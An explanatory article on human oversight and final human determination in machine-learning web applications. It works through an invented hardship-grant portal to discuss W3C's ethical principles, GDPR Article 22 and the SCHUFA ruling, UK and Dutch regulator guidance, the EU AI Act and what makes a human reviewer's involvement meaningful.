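# Human oversight and the final human decision in web applications that use machine learning

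## What final human determination means on the web

Human oversight of machine learning means that people watch, check or make the decisions that a computer model helps to prepare. Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many web applications use it to score job applicants, suspend accounts or screen claims for benefits. Final human determination is a stricter form of oversight that requires a person, not a system, to settle any decision that is grave or hard to reverse.

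The rule came to the web from UNESCO, whose 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. One of the Recommendation's ten principles is "Human oversight and determination". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, member states should ensure that ethical and legal liability for an AI system can always be traced to humans, and people generally should not cede life-and-death decisions to such a system.

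The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, adapted UNESCO's principles in its note *Ethical Principles for Web Machine Learning*. The working group that produced the note develops ways of running models inside the browser, and its charter required an ethical document. More than a hundred sets of AI principles already existed, so the group chose one instead of writing its own. It picked UNESCO's because the consultation had been broad and many countries had backed the result. The group also added a separate principle of autonomy, which it thought UNESCO had left implicit.

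The note lists two requirements under human oversight. The first is that "final human determination should apply" where a decision has a high impact, is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death. The second is that when users cede control to a machine learning system, their decision to do so should be "explicit, fully informed and limited to a specific context". These requirements protect people in different positions. A claimant whose application is screened by a model has not ceded control, because the agency chose the model. The second requirement applies to someone like a traveller who lets a software assistant book a flight, and it concerns the terms on which she cedes control.

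The note gives no test for "high impact" and does not explain what makes a determination final. It is also unclear who has to act. W3C addresses the principles to "ML actors" (specification writers, implementers and web developers), who seldom employ the official making the final decision. W3C does warn that a person who decides with a model's help may trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias.

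The note does not bind anyone either. W3C first published it on 28 June 2022 as a Group Draft Note, a document for guidance only that neither W3C nor its members endorse. A new version followed in January 2024 with the same status, and the publication list of W3C's *Web Machine Learning Working Group* still has it under draft notes. W3C's guide to document types forbids anyone to cite such a draft as a W3C standard. The *Ethical Web Principles*, a more general document, became a W3C Statement, which means that W3C formally reviewed and endorsed it. The machine learning note may also become a Statement. W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025) lists it as a joint deliverable of two groups, and the minutes of W3C's *Web & AI IG meeting* (2026) record a call for more review and strong interest in reviving the work. For now, developers can treat the note as advice, but their duties come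 from legislation.

### The example portal

The example portal is an invented service, with fictional numbers, where people in sudden financial trouble apply online for a hardship grant. The public agency that runs it is the deployer, the organisation that uses a machine learning model to decide about people. The supplier is the software company that built the model.

The portal gets 1,000 applications a week, and the model recommends approving or refusing each one. A recommendation is wrong if it is to refuse an applicant who qualifies under the scheme's rules or to approve one who does not. The term "recommendation" covers any model output on which a decision may rest, such as a score, a rank or a flag.

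| The model recommends | Rightly | Wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Approving | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 90.5% of cases overall, but one in five of its recommended refusals is wrong, compared with one in twenty of its recommended approvals. About 725 applicants qualify each week, and the model recommends refusing 60 of them, or about one in twelve. A wrong refusal can leave a household without money for rent, while a wrong approval costs the agency a grant.

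### One decision, from form to notice

An application begins with the affected person, the person whose case somebody will decide. She types her income, rent and savings into a web form and uploads a bank statement. Agency staff limited what she can report when they chose the questions, and a fact that has no field on the form will not reach the model.

Her browser sends the answers to the agency's server, where the model turns them into a score. Nobody at the agency does anything at this moment. The supplier's engineers shaped the result earlier, when they trained the model, and so did the agency's managers, when they set the score below which the software recommends refusal. *AI & the Web* (Hazaël-Massieux) explains that a model can also run in the browser, or partly in the browser and partly on the server. W3C lists reliance on the browser for welfare decisions as a risk and has no remedy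 for it yet.

The recommendation then appears on a dashboard, a web page where a reviewer works through a queue of cases, considering each recommendation and making or approving the decision. The reviewer sees what the dashboard's designers chose to show her and presses a button. The portal writes a notice from a template and emails it to the applicant in the agency's name. Under W3C's principle of transparency, the applicant should learn that machine learning informed a significant decision about her. She should also have access to the reasons and a way to ask for review and correction.

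In law, the decision may happen before the reviewer presses the button. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. Similarly, in practice, if the reviewer confirms every recommendation she gets, the manager who set the cut-off score has decided more cases than she has.

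### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop needs a person for each decision, while a system with a human on the loop runs by itself as a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before anything gets through, and the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise continue.

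A simple way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens when they are away. Suppose the portal holds every notice until a reviewer presses a button. If she falls ill, the queue grows and no one gets an answer, so she is in the loop. Now suppose the portal sends all notices at the end of the day unless a supervisor holds one back. If the supervisor falls ill, the notices still go out, so the supervisor is on the loop. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the step between the two is a change of kind, and the example supports them, since the computer can act without a person at level six but not at level five.

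What people on the loop can change also depends on when they step in. A supervisor who can stop a notice before it is sent can still change that applicant's outcome, while an auditor who reads last week's logs can only change how the system treats later applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a further term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. They can oversee any number of cases, but they discover harm to an individual late.

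Researchers classify human oversight differently. Baum and Laux would say that a reviewer who can only confirm a refusal or halt the case is in the loop, because no notice goes out without her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) would class the same setup as trivial monitoring, because she can stop the process but cannot steer it to a different result. In its second type, endpoint action, the person determines the outcome after the machine has finished, for instance by choosing among several options. In the third, involved interaction, the person and the machine go back and forth, and the person's answers shape what the machine computes next. On the portal, a reviewer might ask for a missing payslip, enter the new figure and run the model again. This classification is probably more useful to anyone building a dashboard, because it depends on what the controls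 let the reviewer do.

W3C does not link final human determination to either "in the loop" or "on the loop". The natural reading is that a grave decision needs a person in the loop, but the note's broader statement that applications should always be under ultimate human control would allow a person on the loop. Baum and Laux observe that someone who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared monitor with real power to intervene may protect people better. Merely requiring a human decision may also change nothing, because, as Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a person typically already makes the final decision where public bodies use algorithms, particularly in high-stakes settings such as criminal justice and child welfare.

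### What the person is there to do

A reviewer's work can only be judged against a purpose, and rules on oversight often don't specify one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Four purposes matter most for decisions like the portal's: catching errors, attending to the individual case, keeping someone answerable, and showing respect for the affected person.

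Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of human review. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking tax refunds and wages when no reply came, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two figures come from separate groups of cases, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review, and 44% is still a very high error rate. The state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. On the portal, catching errors means finding the 60 wrong refusals and the 35 wrong approvals without overturning the 905 correct recommendations.

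Attending to the individual case is different, because a recommendation can be correct on the data and still wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. On the portal, an applicant's savings might exceed the limit only because she has to pay for a funeral next week. Her case would count among the 240 correct refusals under the written limit, and only a reviewer with discretion to look past the limit could help her. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a distinctive feature of full automation is that usually no further information about the person and her situation is considered.

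Keeping someone answerable means that the applicant, a court or a newspaper can find out who is responsible. W3C has a separate principle that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to people or organisations according to their role. Putting a reviewer's name on the file helps, but it can also misplace the blame. Chiodo and colleagues adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame while a faulty system stays in use. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain, then paid to install a modified version of the same troublesome navigation system on other ships.

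Respect is the hardest of the four to pin down. The argument is that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats her as an object, a bundle of data, however accurate the result. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls this view "neo-Luddite". The disagreement is over whether it is wrong for a machine to judge people at all, or only to judge them badly. This matters in practice because if the supplier improved the model until it outperformed every reviewer, there would be less reason to have a human catch errors, but the argument from respect would be unchanged.

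A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If each refusal notice carries the name of a reviewer who saw only the recommendation and the score, somebody is answerable, at least on paper. But if she confirms all 300 refusals, 60 households that qualify go without a grant. Another agency might have no reviewers and employ an analyst who studies past cases every week. If she discovers that the model misreads irregular wages and the supplier corrects it, that could prevent more errors than a team of reviewers would. But it doesn't help the people the portal has already refused, and no one has listened to them. An agency might instead have a caseworker telephone every refused applicant to hear her out and explain the result, without any power to change it. This shows applicants some courtesy but corrects none of the 60 errors.

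Even a thorough reviewer can correct only the cases she sees. If the agency sends her the 300 recommended refusals and lets the approvals through automatically, she can at best cut the week's errors from 95 to 35, because the remaining 35 are wrong approvals that never reach her. An agency could reasonably accept this if it judges that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval.

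## Deciding which decisions need a human's final word

An agency that sends only refusals to a reviewer has decided that refusals most need a person's attention. It has to make the same choice for every other step, because a web application affects people at many points that its developers never thought of as decisions. A deployer can list those points, rate how badly each could hurt someone, and only then apply the legal tests. Whether a legal test applies often depends on how the deployer arranges the process, so a deployer who starts with the law may arrange the process to avoid it.

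### Listing and rating the steps

The list should include every point where the software affects what a person gets, when she gets it or what officials believe about her. On the example portal, these are the check on the uploaded bank statement, the ranking that orders the reviewers' queue, the fraud flag, the recommended refusal and the recommended approval. The list should also include simple rules, because a form that requires a fixed address excludes homeless applicants before the model scores anyone.

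Each step then gets three ratings. Gravity is how badly a wrong outcome would harm the affected person, reversibility is how fully the deployer could undo that outcome, and ability to wait is how long the person could go without the right one. For example, a grant that arrives in March doesn't reverse an eviction in February, even if the agency pays it in full.

A decision needs a person's final word if a wrong outcome would be grave and either the deployer could not fully undo it or the affected person could not wait for a correction. This test adds urgency to W3C's, which covers impact and reversibility. But urgency also counts against slow human review, since a review on Monday doesn't help someone who needs rent money by Friday. In urgent cases, it is often best to approve automatically and have a person check only the refusals.

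Dutch administrative law contains a practical version of the reversibility rating. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes it in its advice to the government on automated selection, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). An authority may settle a financial claim without first hearing the person only if a later objection can undo the harm completely. The regulator concluded that the software must itself detect cases where this is doubtful. For example, a large, unexpected bill that is due soon could force someone into steps she can't take back. The authority should set such a case aside and let her respond before it decides.

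The ratings should reflect the people a step could hurt most rather than the average applicant, who may have savings to fall back on. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this approach in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Unless a deployer can confidently tell who will be significantly affected, it should apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

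### What the GDPR prohibits

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, that it is a prohibition, which a deployer can breach even if nobody has objected.

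Article 22(2) makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the affected person, authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

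If the agency running the example portal is in the EU and wants to refuse people automatically, it will probably need a law that authorises this, because a hardship grant is not a contract and someone who needs money for rent can hardly consent freely.

National laws differ on this. The Netherlands has a general exception for public bodies, but it excludes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether using a threshold counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Using software to select claims above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that large claims tend to be risky, but not if the reason is that the law sets a different rate above that amount. The portal's model uses patterns in past cases to predict whether an applicant qualifies, so its scoring is profiling.

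Green's survey of oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* found that many places outside the EU have proposed or passed GDPR-style restrictions. Of the 19 policies he counted in this group, 12 include a right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the case as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

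The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to cover calculating a score. The processing was automated, and the effect was significant because, according to the German court's findings, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score is therefore an automated decision in itself if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

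The Court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't have the details. The Court did not settle OQ's own case. As MediaLaws explains in *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role and whether an exception applied.

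The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the portal example, a perfect reviewer would confirm 240 of the 300 recommended refusals and overturn the 60 wrong ones. If the reviewers confirm 297, they have missed at least 57 errors, and the recommendation is nearly decisive. A high confirmation rate is weaker evidence of strong reliance when the model is more accurate, because a careful reviewer would then agree with it more often.

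It is less clear how the judgment applies within a single organisation. SCHUFA calculated the score and a separate company used it, whereas the agency does both and can explain the result itself. A court might therefore examine the refusal instead of the score. But if the reviewer's involvement was not meaningful, the refusal is still a solely automated decision, so the agency can't rely on someone having pressed a button.

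### People who never reach a reviewer

SCHUFA concerned one score and one later decision, but many web applications have more stages. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a model ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. Even if she considers all 50 carefully, she has no part in rejecting the other 950.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five difficulties that such multi-stage profiling creates for Article 22. Early automation can rule out an outcome before a person gets involved, as it does for the 950 applicants. A service can have adequate human input in general while some people get none. It can be unclear which stage contains the decision, and whether an effect must occur or need only be possible. Focusing on the final step can distract from the earlier steps that shaped it. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can derive clear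 and consistent rules for many realistic systems.

Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, gives the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. People may use the estimate in decisions about insurance, housing or credit, and the rule doesn't apply to it because a human decides last. The SCHUFA ruling, which came after her review, now covers some of these cases, but only where the later decision-maker relies strongly on the output. Without settling the legal question, a developer can find the problem by counting how many people drop out at each stage before anyone has seen their case.

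When software selects people for checks, it sends them to a human instead of keeping them away from one. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would allow public bodies to do this without a specific law, on five conditions. The public body must investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand, and check for it again periodically. Consequences may follow only after meaningful human involvement, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The person must also be able to find out that they were selected.

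The regulator applied this to income tax. Dutch software decides which tax returns need a manual check. If a return doesn't need one, the system issues the assessment automatically, using the taxpayer's own figures and other facts the tax office already holds. The regulator accepted this under existing law because the profile affects only the sorting, not the amount assessed. If a return is selected, an official checks whether the assumption behind the selection holds for this taxpayer. This check takes the assessment outside Article 22, as long as the official knows how the selection rule works.

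A check can itself still do harm. In the regulator's view, a request for more information or a foreseeable routine check does not normally have a significant effect. An unannounced home visit triggered only by the software may have one, and so may a flag that the authority shares with other bodies or that leads to a new investigation every year. A Dutch court had considered a similar issue in 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a system that linked government data to detect welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect but no legal effect. It left open whether Article 22 applied, because it was judging the SyRI legislation against the right to private life.

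### The British rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, with its general ban on significant decisions that are solely automated, with Articles 22A to 22D. A deployer may now take most of these decisions if it provides safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* requires the deployer to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

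Two restrictions remain. A deployer may use sensitive data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. For such a decision, it also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes that the law approves in advance. The first restriction could easily affect the portal, because a bank statement may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. If the model uses those payments, the agency may no longer be free to automate the decision.

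The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a deployer's legal position could change without a new Act. Under the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks don't count because they leave some people's cases unexamined. The ICO's consultation on the guidance (2026) closed on 29 May 2026.

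British and Dutch regulators seem to disagree about whether software makes a decision when it applies a simple rule. Britain's ICO thinks it does not if a human set the rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision. If the portal automatically refused everyone with savings above a written limit, the Dutch regulator would apply Article 22, while a British agency might argue that its managers had already made the decision. That argument is weaker if the software has to interpret a bank statement to work out someone's savings.

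### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU AI Act instead regulates systems according to their intended use. Its high-risk list includes systems for filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and judging eligibility for essential public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign people to do so. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. The portal's model is therefore high-risk even if a reviewer decides every case.

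These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the portal's. Article 22 applies now and will still apply after that date. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, a deployer can meet the Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

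| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | AI Act high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The same | Systems with a listed use, such as judging eligibility for benefits |
| Starting point | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, subject to two restrictions | Allowed, with duties for supplier and deployer |
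| If a person is meaningfully involved | The rule no longer applies | The rule no longer applies | The system usually stays on the list |
| Start date | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission also wants to change Article 22. It published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's briefing *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the package as COM(2025) 837. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply even where a human could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that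 the looser contract test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

The proposal is not yet law, and the change may not survive. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft of the member states' compromise text left the change out. That draft is weak evidence of what the Council will defend, because it came months before the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council now has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and deployers in the EU have to follow the existing Article 22 until the institutions adopt a final text.

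### Do these rules reward a token person?

Under both the GDPR and the UK rules, human involvement takes a decision out of scope, which gives deployers a reason to add a person who does very little. If a reviewer on the portal handles 300 recommended refusals a week, she needs five hours at one minute each, or 50 hours at ten minutes each. The quicker review saves the agency 45 hours a week, and an organisation chart would not show the difference.

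This is an old criticism. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition. An earlier EU rule of the same kind had become a "dead letter". The affected person may even be worse off than if the agency had openly automated the decision. The British safeguards, for example, cover only solely automated decisions, so an applicant whose refusal passes through a token reviewer loses her right under these articles to demand a real review.

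Legally, however, adding a token human reviewer shouldn't change whether a decision counts as automated. The UK definition requires human involvement to be meaningful, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would treat a decision as fully automated if the official doesn't understand how the software selects cases. A Future of Privacy Forum review of European case law (FPF, 2022) also found that processing can sometimes count as solely automated despite human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling treats an influential score as a decision in its own right, which further limits the use of token reviewers to avoid the rules.

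The harder problem is proving that a human actually made a decision, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes as almost impossible for an outsider. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to a summary of its report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding can't show how widespread this is, but volunteers seem unlikely to be the worst offenders.

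The objection is therefore right about the incentive to add a reviewer, but wrong about what the law allows. That incentive is weaker under the AI Act, because adding a reviewer doesn't usually take a system off the high-risk list. Under the other two regimes, a deployer can resist it by writing down, for each step, what error or hardship the reviewer is there to prevent. If the reviewer's only purpose is to avoid Article 22, the deployer should treat the step as automated.

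### The case for open automation

Automating a step and providing safeguards is reasonable in some cases. It is fast and consistent, and the deployer is honest with people about how it reached the decision. It also saves reviewers' time for the cases that need it. Reviewing all 1,000 of the portal's weekly applications at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, compared with 50 hours for the recommended refusals alone. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers automated decisions indispensable to public bodies, and the Dutch legislature gives child benefit as one example, where the rules leave officials little to judge. Jisc (2017), which provides digital services to British universities, warned that reading Article 22 as a ban would deter useful technology and push organisations to rely too much on consent. The CJEU has since read it as a ban.

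The main argument against open automation is that its safeguards help only those who use them. Suppose the portal refuses people automatically and a quarter of the 60 wrongly refused applicants contest the decision. Even if they all succeed, 45 households that qualify still go without a grant. People in a crisis may assume the computer was right, or may never read the notice, as often happened with MIDAS in Michigan. An appeal also takes time, and the people who most need the grant are the least able to wait.

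Both arguments are convincing, but for different decisions. Automation with safeguards makes sense where the outcome favours the applicant or the rules leave nothing to judge. It is a poor way to refuse help to someone who urgently needs it, because a wrong refusal leaves her without that help until she manages to get it corrected.

### Which of the portal's steps need a person

The document check usually doesn't need a person. If the software can't read a bank statement, the portal can ask for another copy, which takes the applicant a few minutes. But some banks may issue statements in a format that the software never accepts, and their customers would fail the check every time. After a second failure, the portal should send the document to a member of staff. It should never close an application because of a failed check, since that would in effect refuse the application.

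Ranking is harmless as long as reviewers reach the end of the queue. If they can handle only 200 of the 300 recommended refusals each week, the ranking determines which 100 people wait, and anyone repeatedly ranked at the bottom may never get an answer. The agency needs a maximum waiting time that overrides the ranking and enough reviewers to meet it, but it doesn't need a person to approve each position in the queue.

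A person needs to decide before a fraud flag leads to anything beyond a closer look. The software may send a flagged application to an investigator who knows how the flag works and can dismiss it. It should not hold back a payment by itself, because a week's hold has the same effect as a refusal for a family whose rent is due on Friday. The ICO treats an automatic freeze on a bank account as potentially significant for similar reasons. A person should also decide whether the agency shares the flag with another authority or keeps it for the applicant's next claim.

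All 300 recommended refusals need a person's final word, because a refusal changes the applicant's legal position, a late correction may not save the applicant's home, and one in five of these recommendations is wrong. A person should also have the final word when the software refuses someone, such as the applicant saving for a funeral, under a simple savings limit, even though British law might not count applying that limit as a decision.

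Approvals can go out automatically, because speed matters to the people who get them and most are correct. The 35 wrong approvals are a risk to households as well as to the agency, because the agency might demand the money back after households have spent it. The agency can reduce the risk to households by not reclaiming grants it paid through its own mistake. In the EU, the agency would still need a legal basis for automatic approvals, since they also have a legal effect. A Dutch agency could follow the tax office's example by applying the written limits to the applicant's own figures and using the model only to select applications for a reviewer.

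## What a reviewer needs in order to decide

A reviewer with the final word on the portal's 300 weekly refusals protects applicants only if she can use that authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that anyone overseeing a system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it, she knows which action that is, she is in a fit state to carry it out, and she wants to.

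The list comes largely from philosophical work on moral responsibility. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and she is also effective if she has fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks any of the first three is therefore not morally responsible for a wrong refusal, even if her name is on the notice. An agency that blames her anyway is using her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

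### Four reviewers who each lack one condition

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer with the whole file may see that the model counted a one-off insurance payment as monthly income and press "disagree", but she lacks causal power if her objection goes to a mailbox that nobody reads and the refusal is sent anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, but with software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.

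Having no real choice also seems to change how people see their own part in what happens. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These findings are about feelings, so they don't show that people without a choice would have caught fewer errors.

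Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. A second agency might let its reviewer reverse any refusal with one click but show her only a name, a score of 0.38 and the word "refuse". She couldn't tell which 60 of the 300 refusals were wrong. If she reversed 60 at random, she would correct about 12 errors and approve about 48 people who don't qualify. She needs to know the scheme's rules, what the model tends to get wrong and what will happen if she intervenes, but she doesn't need perfect knowledge.

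Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, means that a reviewer can choose any course open to her and follow it through. It covers more than willpower. A reviewer may have the file, the authority and the intention to help, but if she has read 80 nearly identical applications since the morning, she may miss the line in the bank statement that matters. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person will drift off. If any normal person would fail at a job, the employer has designed it badly.

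Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which here means reducing the risk to applicants while giving due weight to other interests. Suppose the agency pays its reviewers a bonus for each case they close, and confirming a refusal takes a click while overturning one takes a phone call and a written explanation. A reviewer who then confirms too readily has no ill will towards applicants, but her aims no longer fit her role. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates for interview. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of the Dutch regulator's guidance, gives a cruder example, in which a firm that handles claims for insurers tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

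The four conditions are useful for diagnosis because each calls for a different remedy. Training doesn't help a reviewer whose objections go to an unread mailbox, and a better override button doesn't help one who is exhausted. The conditions are less useful for deciding how much is enough to meet them. Sterz and colleagues count a person's knowledge as sufficient when she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so it is nearly true by definition that someone who meets all four conditions will be effective. The agency has to measure the reviewer's work to find out whether ten minutes is long enough and whether she needs to see three months of bank statements or six, because the definition doesn't specify either.

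### The people around her

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions works on one case at a time. If the model misreads the wages of seasonal workers, she can correct each refusal she notices, but the model will keep making the same error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats oversight as work spread across several people. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, separates three layers of oversight.

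Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the portal's reviewer stops a wrong refusal. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and changes the system, such as by retraining the model or redesigning the reviewer's job. At the agency, an analyst might notice that reviewers keep overturning refusals of seasonal workers. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might discover that notices sometimes go out before the review is finished and order the agency to stop sending them.

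The layers depend on each other for information. The analyst can find the pattern in seasonal wages only if reviewers record why they overturned a refusal, and the agency can get the problem fixed only if its contract obliges the supplier to respond. Otherwise, reviewers may keep correcting the same mistake for years.

The reviewer's place in the framework is less clear. The framework distinguishes the task, which people may do with the help of AI, from the oversight of that task. In its main medical example, the radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans is part of the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is part of the oversight. But elsewhere, a radiologist correcting an AI-written report is an example of real-time oversight. The portal's reviewer does both, since she decides whether someone gets a grant and checks the model in the process. She can't independently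 check her own decisions, so someone else has to check the results that she and the model produce together.

A reviewer's relations with managers and colleagues may matter as much as the dashboard. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that people may not feel free to contradict a system in a very hierarchical organisation, or in one that punishes mistakes harshly. It also describes a manager who sees at once that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but who has never been told how to correct the record. Both problems can occur even when the dashboard has a good override button.

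Sterz and colleagues expect reviewers to pay more attention when they have to explain their decisions. But if reviewers have to file a report only when they override the system, they may stop overriding it. An agency can avoid this by asking for the same short record whether a reviewer confirms a refusal or overturns it.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Afterwards, the participants asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and exchange with other overseers. This workshop exercise is evidence of what people in that position ask for, but it doesn't show that meeting those requests leads to better decisions.

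### What regulators count as involvement

Regulators have had to turn similar ideas into tests, because a person's involvement can determine which rules apply. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, the British ICO asks whether a person has real influence over a decision before the organisation applies it, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Her involvement is not meaningful if she passes on the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate.

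The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions sets five criteria that it expects a reviewer to meet each time she decides about someone. She should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should also take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. People who only designed the system or entered the data don't count as reviewers, because they never consider the result for a particular person. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

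These criteria could still change. The ICO says its guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and in November 2026 it still described its guidance products on the subject as "forthcoming".

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sorts its questions under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft of March 2025 explains them in detail, and the regulator's announcement of the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same four. The regulator wrote the guidance to help people who design human review, and warns in the draft that it is not a checklist.

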